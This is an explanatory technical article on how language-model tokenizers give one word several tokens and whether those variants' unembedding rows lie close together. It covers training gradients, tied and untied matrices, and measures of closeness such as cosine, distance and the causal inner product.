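# Clustering of case, spacing and inflection variants of a word in language model unembedding space

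## Unembedding rows and the many tokens of one word

A language model is a program that continues text. Before the model processes the text, a second program, the tokenizer, splits it into tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or a word with the space before it. The model then computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next.

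Common words appear several times in a model's vocabulary. In GPT-4's vocabulary, which OpenAI published in 2022 as cl100k, "to" has one token with a leading space and another without. Land and Meister (2026) point out in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* that "the", "The" and "THE" typically have a token each. Each of these tokens has its own vector. Interpretability researchers often treat the score of a single token as the score of the word, or even of the idea behind the word. Whether this is justified depends on how the vectors of these tokens relate to one another.

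### From hidden state to probability

At each position in the text, the layers of the model produce a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A last normalisation step rescales this vector, and the result is the final hidden state, h. The model compares h with one stored vector per token. Together these vectors form the unembedding matrix, and the vector u_i that belongs to token i is that token's unembedding row. (Some papers write the vectors as columns, which changes nothing in the arithmetic.) The dot product of row and hidden state is the token's logit:

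z_i = u_i · h

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, with the sum running over the whole vocabulary:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A toy model might have hidden states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, " walk", " run" and " Walk", each with a leading space. If the hidden state after "She went for a" is (1, 1) and their unembedding rows are (1.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, −1), the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

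If every logit in this example rose by 10, the probabilities would stay the same, because the common factor cancels. Training therefore never fixes the general level of the logits. Formal, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *SPARSEUP* when they built search tools on the logits of models that fill in masked words. Before they could use the logits, they had to subtract a constant from all of them, which they chose so that only about one in a thousand stayed positive. The constant was 15 for ModernBERT, a recent model of this type, and 56 for the older RoBERTa-large, so a logit of 20 would be exceptional in ModernBERT but ordinary in RoBERTa-large.

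Comparisons between two tokens are on firmer ground. The denominator of the softmax drops out, which leaves

p_i / p_j = exp((u_i − u_j) · h)

so whatever makes the model prefer " walk" to " Walk" in a given context has to pass through the difference between their two rows. In the toy model that difference is (0.5, 1.5), its dot product with h is 2, and " walk" comes out about 7.4 times as likely. If the two rows were identical, both tokens would have the same probability in every context, and the model could never learn where a capital letter belongs.

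### Input embeddings, tied models and untied models

A model also has a vector for each input token, called the input embedding, which it looks up by the token's number in the vocabulary. A tied model uses one matrix for both input embeddings and unembedding rows, while an untied model uses a separate matrix for each.

OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's Gemma models have tied embedding and unembedding matrices, while Meta's Llama 3 8B and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 7B have untied ones. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the dense models with up to 4 billion parameters are tied, and those with 8 billion or more are untied. For models with public weights, the setting is in the configuration file, usually under the name "tie_word_embeddings". Outsiders generally cannot tell whether a closed model's matrices are tied.

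Tying saves memory, which matters most in small models. The largest model trained in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) uses GPT-4's vocabulary and vectors of 1,536 numbers. One embedding or unembedding matrix of that size takes up about 154 million of the model's 918 million parameters.

Readers need to know which matrix a measurement of "word embeddings" concerns. A result about input embeddings also applies to unembedding rows in a tied model, but it may not in an untied model, where training could bring " walk" and " Walk" together in one matrix and leave them further apart in the other. For this reason, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, compute the average difference between changed word forms and their base forms (the dictionary forms, such as "walk" for "walked") separately for each matrix.

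### Why a tokenizer gives one word several tokens

Most current vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from single bytes or characters and counts how often each neighbouring pair occurs in a large body of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, then repeats the count and merge until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Frequent strings end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay split into several.

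The procedure does not link the forms of a word. A capital W and a small w are different bytes, so the merges that build "walk" do not build "Walk". Most tokenizers also attach each space to the word after it before merging starts. This avoids a separate token for the space but makes " walk" and "walk" different strings. A word can be written in lowercase, with a capital first letter or in all capitals, and with or without a leading space, so it can have up to six tokens. Each inflected form, such as a plural or past tense, can have up to six more.

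Token numbers do not help identify variants of a word either. Nostalgebraist's blog post *bpe blues* showed that in GPT-2's vocabulary, "Example" is token 16281 without a leading space and token 17934 with one. A model has to learn from text that the two are the same word.

The table below shows documented token splits in GPT-4's vocabulary, where "␣" marks a leading space. The forms of "walk" come from Reif and colleagues, those of "together" from Land and Meister, and those of "strawberry" from Rabe and colleagues.

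| Form in the text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| ␣walk | ␣walk |
| ␣Walk | ␣Walk |
| ␣walks (plural noun or verb) | ␣walks |
| ␣walked | ␣walked |
| ␣walkable | ␣walk + able |
| ␣together | ␣together |
| together | to + gether |
| strawberry | str + aw + berry |
| Strawberry | Str + aw + berry |
| (strawberry | (str + aw + berry |
| STRAWBERRY | several pieces, the last of them ERRY |

A form gets its own token only if that exact string is frequent enough, so one form of a word can be a single token while another is split into pieces. Land and Meister count 5,178 words in cl100k that are a single token with a leading space but split without one, or the reverse. In 89% of these, the split version has exactly two pieces. The two versions need not share any piece, as with "together".

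GPT-2's tokenizer has the same unevenness. It encodes " farther" as one token but splits " Farther", the form used at the start of a sentence, into " F", "art" and "her". To write the capitalized form, the model must first output " F", which also begins many unrelated words, so the logit for " F" is not specific to "farther".

Punctuation adds more forms. Rabe and colleagues list 16 spellings of "strawberry" that differ in capitals, spaces, brackets and other marks, and find 22 distinct tokens in them. In languages with more endings, the forms of a word are spread over even more tokens. Those of the German adjective "hoch" (high) use 19 distinct tokens, not counting variants in capitals and spacing.

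### How many variants vocabularies contain

Land and Meister found that cl100k stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words as single tokens. On average, these words have 4.2 of the six possible forms, and 771 have all six. Some words have more than six because the vocabulary also has tokens that join a word to a punctuation mark. Rabe and colleagues found that "Apple" occurs eleven times.

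*On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the most systematic figures for whole vocabularies. It defines two tokens as near duplicates if they differ only in capitals, surrounding space or a plural ending. The near-duplicate rate is the share by which a vocabulary shrinks when each group of near duplicates becomes one entry.

| Vocabulary | Size | Space | Capitals | Plural | All three |
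|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100k | 19% | 24% | 9% | 43% |
| Claude 2.1 | 65k | 25% | 23% | 9% | 46% |
| Llama 1 and 2 | 32k | 17% | 31% | 22% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B | 32k | 15% | 32% | 23% | 37% |
| Gemma 7B | 256k | 21% | 20% | 7% | 39% |

The single rates add up to more than the combined rate because the groups overlap. The plural rule drops a final "s" from any token of at least four characters, which produces some false matches.

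More seriously, near duplicates are not always variants of the same word. Schäfer and colleagues inspected 100 random pairs that differ only in a space and judged 53 highly similar in meaning. About half of the rest appeared in clearly different contexts, such as " he" the pronoun and "he" inside "breathe". The others were fragments too short to have a clear meaning. The space column therefore overstates how many tokens are second copies of a word, perhaps by a factor of two.

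Reif and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only tokens with a leading space, since a token without one can be part of another word ("ask" in "task"). Of the 41,300 tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary that consist of a space and English letters, they find about 24,600 in a dictionary of word forms. Ignoring capitals reduces these to 17,700. Grouping inflected and derived forms as well leaves 14,300 base forms, 42% fewer than the 24,600. The similarity to the 43% in the table is a coincidence, because the two counts cover different tokens and merge different kinds of forms.

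The share of tokens with spacing or capital variants depends on the language. Land and Meister trained byte-pair vocabularies of about 34,700 tokens on six languages and counted every token that has a partner differing only by a leading space or only by capitals. In English, 25.3% had a space partner and 37.4% a capital partner. In Korean, which has no capital letters, the shares were 38.8% and 3.5%. Both members of a pair count here, so merging the English space pairs would shrink the vocabulary by roughly 13%, somewhat less than the 15% to 17% for the Llama and Mistral vocabularies of similar size. Formal and colleagues merged all ModernBERT forms that differ in capitals or in the word-start marker, which reduced the output entries from about 50,000 to about 34,000.

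Most of these counts describe older vocabularies. The figures for cl100k appeared between 2024 and 2026, but the vocabulary dates from 2022. According to a University of New Mexico teaching page, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 use a newer vocabulary, o200k, which has 200,019 tokens, compared with 100,277 in cl100k.

Some of the findings about older vocabularies probably apply to newer ones. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the vocabularies of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 are based on that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that GPT-4o's 200,000 tokens include most of the entries in the other vocabularies it compared. But the comparison first normalised the markers for spaces, so it is weak evidence about space variants. It also doesn't establish the rate, which depends on what the additional 100,000 tokens are.

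Llama 3 and Llama 4 share less than half of their vocabulary, according to *TokDrift* (2025). Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced an updated tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, so the rate for Claude 2.1 cannot be assumed to hold for current Claude models.

A tokenizer can also be designed to avoid much of the duplication. Land and Meister, who drew on a reverse-engineering of Claude's tokenizer, mark word boundaries with a special token instead of attaching spaces to words, which removes all space duplicates. Adding codes for capitals lowers the English share of capital partners only from 37.4% to 33.6%, because frequent capitalised forms still get their own tokens.

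For a 2026 model, a near-duplicate rate of around 40% is therefore reasonable only as a first guess. If the model's vocabulary is public, researchers can count its variants directly.

### Three questions about the rows

Each of these tokens has its own unembedding row, but the token counts don't show whether the rows of a word's variants lie close together. Establishing that comes first, and it requires a sensible measure of closeness. If the rows are close, the cause could be the variants' shared meaning, their shared letters, or the contexts in which they occur.

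A human reader sees "What", "what" and " what" as one word, but a model can give them different weights in its output, as *Enhancing Lexicon-Based Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2025) points out. How much one token's score reveals about the word therefore matters to anyone who reads a single logit.

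## How training sets the distance between two variants' rows

Before training, every row consists of random numbers, so the rows of " now" and " Now" are no more alike than those of any other two tokens. Training then adjusts all rows to improve the model's predictions. The rule for these adjustments determines when the rows of two variants can end up close together.

### How one training step moves a row

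A training example consists of a context, which the model turns into a hidden state h, and the token y that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to y:

L = −log p_y = −u_y · h + log Σ_j exp(u_j · h)

The gradient of the loss with respect to a row describes how the loss changes when that row changes. The row u_k of any token k appears in the sum, which contributes p_k h to the gradient. If k is the token that came next, u_k also appears in the first term, which contributes −h. Together this gives:

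∂L/∂u_k = (p_k − 1) h, if k came next

∂L/∂u_k = p_k h, if another token came next

*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) gives this gradient for recurrent networks, then the main type of language model. The same gradient applies to any model that takes a softmax over dot products. Gradient descent moves each row a small step against its gradient, so the row of the token that came next moves towards h, and it moves further the lower the probability the model gave that token. Every other row moves away from h, in proportion to the probability the model gave its token.

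In the toy model of the previous section, h was (1, 1) and the probabilities of " walk", " run" and " Walk" were 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If " walk" comes next and the step size is 1, both numbers in its row rise by 0.335. The numbers in the row of " run" fall by 0.245 and those in the row of " Walk" by 0.090. In this context, the step makes " walk" about 17 times as likely as " Walk", up from about 7.4 times.

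Nothing in the formula links the variants of a word. When " walk" is the next token, the row of " Walk" moves away from the hidden state, just as the row of an unrelated token would. Two variants can develop similar rows only if they follow contexts with similar hidden states.

Training also changes the hidden states. The gradient with respect to h is Σ_j p_j u_j − u_y, so each step moves h towards u_y, the row of the next token. If two variants already have similar rows, the hidden states that precede them get similar adjustments, which can make the rows even more similar.

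### From single steps to the statistics of the text

Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, average these steps over a whole training set. In the notation used here, their result for an unembedding row is

du_k/dt = f_k m_k − mean(p_k h)

where f_k is the share of contexts in which token k comes next, m_k is the mean hidden state of those contexts, and the last mean runs over all contexts. Early in training, all tokens have nearly the same probability, so the last term is nearly the same for every row. The differences between rows then come from f_k m_k. A token's contexts set the direction in which its row moves, and its frequency sets the speed. The row stops moving once the two terms are equal.

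In Yao and Xu's simplest model, the hidden state is the sum of the input embeddings of all tokens in the context. The mean hidden state before token k, m_k, then depends on how likely each token in the vocabulary is to occur in the context, given that k comes next. They call the list of these probabilities a probability signature. If two tokens have similar signatures and similar frequencies, their rows start to move in similar directions.

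Yao and Xu tested the idea on small addition tasks and on language models they trained on parts of the Pile, a public text collection, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They report that the signatures match the similarities among token embeddings, most clearly for the most similar pairs.

This signature records which tokens occur in the context but not their order, which matters for capitals and spaces. In a long text, a full stop occurs somewhere before almost every " now" and almost every " Now", and the difference is whether it comes directly before the token. The hidden states of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, carry information about order. From the signature alone, we would therefore expect the rows for " now" and " Now" to be more similar than a transformer needs them to be to predict the two tokens well.

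### What the difference between two rows encodes

For two tokens with rows u and u′ and probabilities p and p′, taking the logarithm of the ratio formula in the previous section gives

(u − u′) · h = log(p / p′)

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the two tokens in that context. It is zero when they are equally likely and positive when the first is more likely. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in real text. Training therefore moves the difference u − u′ towards a vector whose dot product with every hidden state gives the true log-odds.

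As the previous section showed, two tokens with identical rows have the same probability in every context, so their rows must differ if one token is to be more likely than the other, even by a constant ratio. If one spelling of a word were always three times as likely as the other, the difference between their rows, u − u′, would need a dot product of log 3, or about 1.1, with every hidden state.

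If two tokens are equally likely in every context, the difference between their rows, u − u′, is perpendicular to every hidden state. The rows must then be identical if the hidden states span the space. Otherwise, they can differ in a direction perpendicular to all hidden states without affecting the predictions.

When context decides between two variants, training pushes their rows apart, but the gradient that does this fades as the wrong form loses probability. Suppose the context always settles whether a word has a capital. If the two rows are identical, the correct form gets half of the word's probability, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss each time the word occurs. Log-odds of 3 in favour of the correct form reduce this extra loss to 0.05, and log-odds of 7 reduce it to 0.001, so most of the benefit comes from a moderate separation.

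### A lower bound on the distance

The identity also gives a minimum distance between two rows. Let D be the difference between the log-odds in two contexts with hidden states h₁ and h₂. Subtracting the identity for one context from the identity for the other gives

D = |(u − u′) · (h₁ − h₂)|

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|u − u′| ≥ D / |h₁ − h₂|

Suppose that " Now" is about 1,100 times as likely as " now" directly after a full stop, and that the reverse is true in the middle of a sentence. The log-odds are then about +7 and −7, so the difference between them, D, is 14. If the two hidden states are 5 apart, the rows must be at least 14 / 5 = 2.8 apart.

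The angle between rows at this distance depends on their length. If two rows have the same length r and are at least d apart, their cosine is at most 1 − d²/(2r²). With d = 2.8, the cosine can be as high as 0.96 for rows of length 10, but only 0.02 for rows of length 2. Rows that produce the same separation in the predictions can therefore be nearly parallel or nearly perpendicular, which is one reason cosine alone is a poor measure of closeness.

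The scale of the hidden states matters just as much. In many models, the last normalisation scales the numbers in h to a typical size of about 1, before a learned rescaling. Without that rescaling, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has a length of 64, and two of them can be up to 128 apart. The two rows then need to be only 0.11 apart for D = 14, so two rows of length 1 could have a cosine as high as 0.994. The bound excludes identical rows in every model, but if the hidden states are long, almost identical rows can be enough to separate two variants.

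The differences between variants also have to share a limited number of dimensions. *onóna* (2026) cites the known result that the matrix of a model's log-probabilities over all contexts has rank at most d + 1, where d is the number of entries in h. A vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of pairs of variants, but the few thousand entries in h determine the log-odds of all of them. Many pairs must therefore depend on the same directions in h. For example, one direction that marks the start of a sentence could serve many capitalised forms.

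### Why input embeddings can behave differently

Input embeddings receive a different gradient from unembedding rows. A training step changes a token's input embedding only if the token occurs in the context, and the change depends on how that embedding affected the predictions that followed. Two tokens therefore get similar input embeddings if they have similar effects on the text after them, but similar unembedding rows if they appear after similar text.

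"Now" without a space typically starts a line or follows an opening quotation mark, while " now" follows another word. The preceding text usually determines which form is correct, so the model needs clearly different log-odds for the two. But both forms mean the same thing and similar text can follow either, so their input embeddings can be closer together than their unembedding rows.

Other variants may differ more in the text that follows them than in the text that precedes them. " dog" and " dogs" can both follow "She saw the", but the singular calls for "is" and the plural for "are" later in the sentence. How much this matters on each side depends on how often the earlier text already shows whether the noun is singular or plural, as "a" and "two" do.

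In *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024) draw the same distinction from theory and experiments. They find that words with similar meanings tend to have similar input embeddings, while words that appear in similar contexts have similar output embeddings. Using one matrix for both is suitable only to the extent that words with similar meanings also appear in similar contexts, which is the distributional hypothesis of the title. Variants such as "Now" and " now" fit this assumption only in part.

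### Exact duplicates

If context never favours one of two tokens, their rows should converge. Suppose a random draw decides between the tokens each time, with equal chances, and write δ = u − u′. The averaged gradient formula then gives

d|δ|²/dt = −2 · mean[(p + p′) · (δ · h) · tanh(δ · h / 2)]

The hyperbolic tangent has the same sign as its argument, so the product inside the brackets is never negative and the distance never grows. The formula contains the pair's total probability, p + p′, so frequent pairs converge faster. The derivation assumes an untied model and plain gradient descent on the average loss. Actual training uses random batches and more elaborate update rules, so the derivation predicts the tendency but not the exact path.

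Schäfer and colleagues created such pairs by giving every token in a vocabulary of about 16,000 a twin and replacing each token in the training text with one of its two forms at random. They trained a small transformer with 12 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states on 1.2 billion tokens from books. For comparison, they trained the same model with the original vocabulary on all of the data and on parts of it. They repeated the main comparison with a larger model and 2.8 billion tokens.

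The table shows each model's perplexity on new text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better. For the models with twins, the probabilities of both forms are summed, so the models aren't penalized for failing to guess which form was randomly chosen.

| Vocabulary and training data | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Original vocabulary, all data | 21.9 | 16.3 |
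| Original vocabulary, 85% of the data | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| Original vocabulary, 50% of the data | 25.3 | not tested |
| Every token doubled, all data | 22.7 | 16.7 |

Each form in the doubled vocabulary occurs half as often as the original token. Even so, the doubled model did much better than the model trained on half the data, so it carried over most of what it learned about one form to the other. It still performed as if it had been trained on about 15% less data, and this gap stayed roughly the same with up to three times as much data. When Schäfer and colleagues doubled only part of the vocabulary, the gap grew roughly in line with the share of doubled tokens. For a vocabulary with about 41% duplicates, close to the near-duplicate rate of real vocabularies, they estimated that data efficiency fell by about 10%.

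The input embeddings of twins had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, with higher values for frequent tokens. A further test showed that the model used twins in much the same way when reading. Schäfer and colleagues fine-tuned it on language-understanding tasks with only one form of each token, keeping the embedding layer fixed. Its accuracy was 71% both with that form and with the other, which it had not seen during fine-tuning.

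The cosine of 0.8 is probably not a result about unembedding rows, because the model was almost certainly untied, with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. *The Languini Kitchen* (Stanić, Ashley and colleagues, 2023) describes the code and model designs that Schäfer and colleagues used, and lists 110.6 million parameters for the small model with the original vocabulary. The layers have about 85 million parameters, and a matrix with 16,384 rows of 768 numbers has 12.6 million. Two such matrices and a small table of positions bring the total to 110.6 million, whereas a tied model would have about 98 million.

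Schäfer and colleagues prove that in an ideal model, either twin's unembedding row could replace the other's without changing any prediction. Their evidence on how far a real model falls short of this is indirect. They duplicated half of the vocabulary and left the other half alone, and the average loss rose by 0.018 on the duplicated tokens and by 0.012 on the others. The rise was largest for rare tokens.

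Doubling the outputs would not hurt a model that only counts how often each token follows a given context, because the counts of the two forms add up to the original count. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the extra loss arises because each twin's output row receives half as many updates, so the rows of rare twins stay poorly aligned. More precisely, every row changes at every step, and doubling halves only the number of steps that move a row towards a hidden state. The explanation is plausible, but the doubled tokens also appeared in the contexts, and Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate the effects of doubling the contexts from those of doubling the outputs.

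Real variants are further apart. In the same study, natural near duplicates had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4, and merging them made predictions worse.

### Rare variants

The forms of a word differ greatly in frequency. Stanić and colleagues found that token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a token's frequency is proportional to one over its rank. They also point out that the number of training steps on a token is proportional to its frequency. In the experiment with twins, much of the progress on one form carried over to another, though less did for rare tokens. Stanić and colleagues had thought that progress would not carry over between forms.

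When Schäfer and colleagues made one twin rarer than the other, the cosine similarity of their embeddings (probably again the input embeddings) depended mainly on how often the rarer twin occurred. The same should hold for unembedding rows, because a row that training has rarely moved towards a hidden state keeps much of its random starting value. A low similarity between " now" and " NOW" may therefore mean that they appear in different contexts, or only that " NOW" was too rare in the training data.

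Frequency also affects the length of a row. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) examined OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute with about one billion parameters, after 20 billion tokens of training. In the untied version, the length of unembedding rows increased with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then decreased for the most frequent tokens. Two variants with different frequencies can therefore have rows of different lengths, which separates the rows even if they point in the same direction.

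The input embeddings had hardly changed at that stage, and most still had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0. The untied model's unembedding rows generally changed faster than its input embeddings. After 20,000 steps, the unembedding rows had an average cosine of about 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input embeddings.

### Tied models

In a tied model, each token has a single vector for both input and output, and its gradient is the sum of the input and output gradients. Press and Wolf predicted that the output role would dominate, because it changes every row at every step while the input role changes only the rows of tokens in the input. To test this, they ranked pairs of words by cosine in each matrix and compared the rankings. In the larger of their two recurrent networks, the ranking from the tied matrix correlated at 0.77 with the ranking from the untied output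 matrix and at 0.45 with the one from the untied input matrix. The two untied rankings correlated at only 0.16 with each other.

Lopardo and colleagues found the same tendency in transformers when they compared a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B. Separate training runs produce different coordinate systems, so a token's vectors from two runs have a cosine near zero even if the matrices have the same structure. The researchers therefore fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other before measuring the cosines. The tied vectors then had an average cosine of 0.719 with the untied unembedding rows and 0.525 with the untied input embeddings. For the tied GPT-Neo-2.7B and the untied Pythia-2.8B, the values were 0.637 and 0.507. A comparison of each token's nearest neighbours, which bears more directly on whether variants cluster, showed the same tendency.

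They also looked for the cause of the resemblance between tied and output matrices. During the first 1,000 steps of training a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the gradient on the shared matrix came from its use as the output matrix. When they multiplied the input gradient by five, the shared matrix's similarity to the untied unembedding rows after 10,000 steps fell from 0.384 to 0.369, and its similarity to the untied input embeddings rose from 0.216 to 0.222. These shifts are in the expected direction, but they are small and each setting had only one training run. The two OLMo versions also used different editions of the training data. The evidence for the cause is therefore weaker than the evidence for the resemblance, which is well supported because it appears in several model families and in much older networks.

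Many small and medium-sized models still tie their embedding and unembedding matrices. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 3.2 and the small open model SmolLM2 as examples, and names DeepSeek-V3-Base as one of the large models that keep the two matrices separate.

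## How to measure whether two rows are close

Whether the rows of " now" and " Now" count as close depends on the measure, because many sets of rows give exactly the same predictions. The rows of two variants can point in nearly the same direction in one set and be at right angles in another.

### Different rows with identical predictions

Take three tokens with the rows a = (3, 1), b = (3, −1) and c = (1, 2). For the hidden state h = (1, 1), their logits are 4, 2 and 3. Adding (10, 10) to every row raises all three logits by 20, and the softmax cancels the increase. The same holds for any shared vector v and any hidden state, since

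(u_i + v) · h = u_i · h + v · h

and the last term is the same for every token. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses this to show that subtracting the mean row from every row leaves all probabilities unchanged.

A change of coordinates can also leave the predictions intact. Divide the first number of every row by 3 and multiply the first number of every hidden state by 3. The rows become (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1/3, 2), the hidden state becomes (3, 1), and the logits are still 4, 2 and 3. More generally, any invertible matrix A can multiply the rows if its inverse transpose multiplies the hidden states:

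(A u) · (A⁻ᵀ h) = u · h

The table shows how the two changes affect the cosines and distances in the example.

| Rows | Cosine a–b | Cosine a–c | Distance a–b | Distance a–c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| (10, 10) added to every row | 0.995 | 0.992 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| First number divided by 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

In the original rows, b is the nearest neighbour of a by both measures. After the division, c is the nearest neighbour of a, although the model's predictions are the same.

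Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the training loss depends on the rows only through the probabilities, so it is the same for all of these versions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that these two changes are the only ones that leave the probabilities unchanged. If two sets of rows and hidden states always give the same softmax probabilities, an invertible matrix and a shared vector turn one set into the other. The proof assumes that the hidden states, and the differences between rows, span the whole space.

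### What each measure ignores

Five measures are commonly used or follow directly from the literature. Here u and u′ are the rows of two tokens and m is the mean row.

- Raw cosine is u · u′ / (|u| |u′|), the cosine of the angle between the rows as stored.
- Centred cosine is the same quantity for u − m and u′ − m.
- Euclidean distance is |u − u′|.
- Neighbour rank is the position of u′ when all other rows are sorted by their closeness to u.
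- The causal inner product, which Park and colleagues introduced, weights differences between rows by the inverse of the rows' covariance matrix.

| Measure | Shared vector added | Rotation | All rows scaled equally | Uneven stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | changes | same | same | changes |
| Centred cosine | same | same | same | changes |
| Euclidean distance | same | same | changes | changes |
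| Neighbour rank by distance or centred cosine | same | same | same | can change |
| Causal inner product | same | same | same | same |

The table is consistent with *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026), which gives a more general list of which transformations preserve common measures of a model's internal vectors. The mismatch between cosine and training also exists in older word embeddings. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) shows that only rotations and uniform scaling preserve their cosines, while a wider set of transformations leaves their training objective unchanged.

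A weakness of centred cosine, not shown in the table, is that it depends on which mean is subtracted. The usual mean gives " the" the same weight as a token that never occurs. Subtracting a mean weighted by token frequency would also leave the probabilities unchanged, but would give different cosines. Euclidean distance is the same whichever mean is subtracted, so both measures are worth reporting.

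Neighbour rank needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but the nearest of 100,000 rows may still be far away. Rank is also asymmetric, so " now" can be the nearest neighbour of " NOW" while dozens of other tokens are closer to " now" than " NOW" is. If a word has six forms in the vocabulary, then for each form at least one of the other five must rank fifth or lower, however tightly the forms cluster.

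### The gain of the final normalisation

The uneven stretching in the example occurs in real models, because the final normalisation ends with a learned rescaling. This step multiplies each number by its own factor, called the gain. If x is the vector before this step (in most recent models, its length is √d for d numbers), g is the gain and ⊙ stands for multiplying two vectors number by number, the logit is

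u · (g ⊙ x) = (g ⊙ u) · x

The gain can therefore be treated as part of the hidden state or part of the row. If the stored rows are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1/3, 2) and the gain is (3, 1), multiplying each row elementwise by the gain gives a, b and c. This raises the cosine between the first two rows from 0 to 0.80. Two researchers who measure the same model can get different cosines if only one uses software that folds the gain into the matrix.

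Folding the gain into the rows is the better choice for unembedding rows. In an untied model, multiplying a column of the stored matrix by 3 and dividing the matching gain by 3 does not change what the model computes, so cosines of stored rows partly reflect an arbitrary split of scale between the matrix and the gain. Folding removes this arbitrariness. It also limits the other linear changes of coordinates to rotations and reflections, because every x has length √d and only those maps keep all vectors of that length at that length. Neither changes centred cosines or distances. Park and colleagues consider only the softmax, so their argument allows more changes of coordinates than a model with such a normalisation does.

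Folding also simplifies the link between distance and log-odds from the previous section. If two folded rows are a distance δ apart, the log-odds between their tokens is at most δ√d in absolute value.

Older models such as GPT-2 use a normalisation that also subtracts the vector's mean and adds a learned bias. The subtraction makes x perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), so any part of a folded row in that direction does not affect the logits and should be removed before measuring. The bias adds a constant to each token's logit, which the folded row does not include.

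A tied model stores one matrix for both the input embeddings and the unembedding. Folding applies only to the output side, so the folded rows no longer equal the input embeddings.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues wanted an inner product that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. They start from concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French and male or female. An inner product is causal, in their terms, if the directions of such concepts are perpendicular under it. They then assume that in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two such concepts are uncorrelated. This leaves a family of candidates, from which they take the simplest:

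⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ C⁻¹ y

Here x and y are differences between rows, and C is the covariance matrix of all unembedding rows, with every token weighted equally. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled reason to prefer this member of the family.

The distance between two variants with unembedding rows u and u′ is the square root of (u − u′)ᵀ C⁻¹ (u − u′), where C is the covariance matrix of all the rows. Adding the same vector to every row does not change this distance, and neither does an invertible linear change of coordinates, because C changes to compensate. The distance gives less weight to directions in which the rows vary more. If thousands of capitalised tokens differ from their lowercase forms in the same direction, a capital letter therefore adds less to the distance than an equally long step in a direction in which the rows vary little. Noise in such a low-variance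 direction also gets more weight.

Park and colleagues compared the causal inner product with the ordinary dot product for 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. They were surprised that most independent concepts were already nearly perpendicular under the ordinary product. The clearest exception was the direction from frequent to rare words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts under the ordinary product and much less under the causal one. In Gemma 2B, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the causal product captured the relations between concepts but the ordinary one did not. They suggest this is because sharing the matrix makes the origin of the space meaningful. But concept directions are based on differences between word vectors, so a vector shared by all words cancels out, and unevenly stretched coordinates seem a more direct explanation.

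Perpendicular directions are weak evidence for the causal product. The blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality in this line of work appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. For single rows, some of this orthogonality follows from arithmetic. Weighting by C⁻¹ makes any three rows in two dimensions equally far apart, unless they lie on a line. For 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 2 7B, the same weighting makes the typical size of a centred cosine about 0.015, whatever the original rows were, as long as the reweighted rows have similar lengths. A cosine near zero between two tokens is therefore uninformative, but a cosine of 0.5 between two variants still stands out.

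Using the hidden states also avoids the choice of coordinates. For a hidden state h, the dot product (u − u′) · h is the log-odds between the two tokens, and it stays the same if the same vector is added to both rows or the coordinates are changed. Its standard deviation over many contexts shows how strongly the context changes the model's choice between two variants. If " Now" is favoured by log-odds of 7 in half the contexts and " now" by 7 in the other half, the standard deviation is 7. The word should be plausible in these contexts, because log-odds between two very unlikely tokens hardly matter. This measure requires running the model on text and applies only to unembedding rows.

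### What makes unrelated rows look similar

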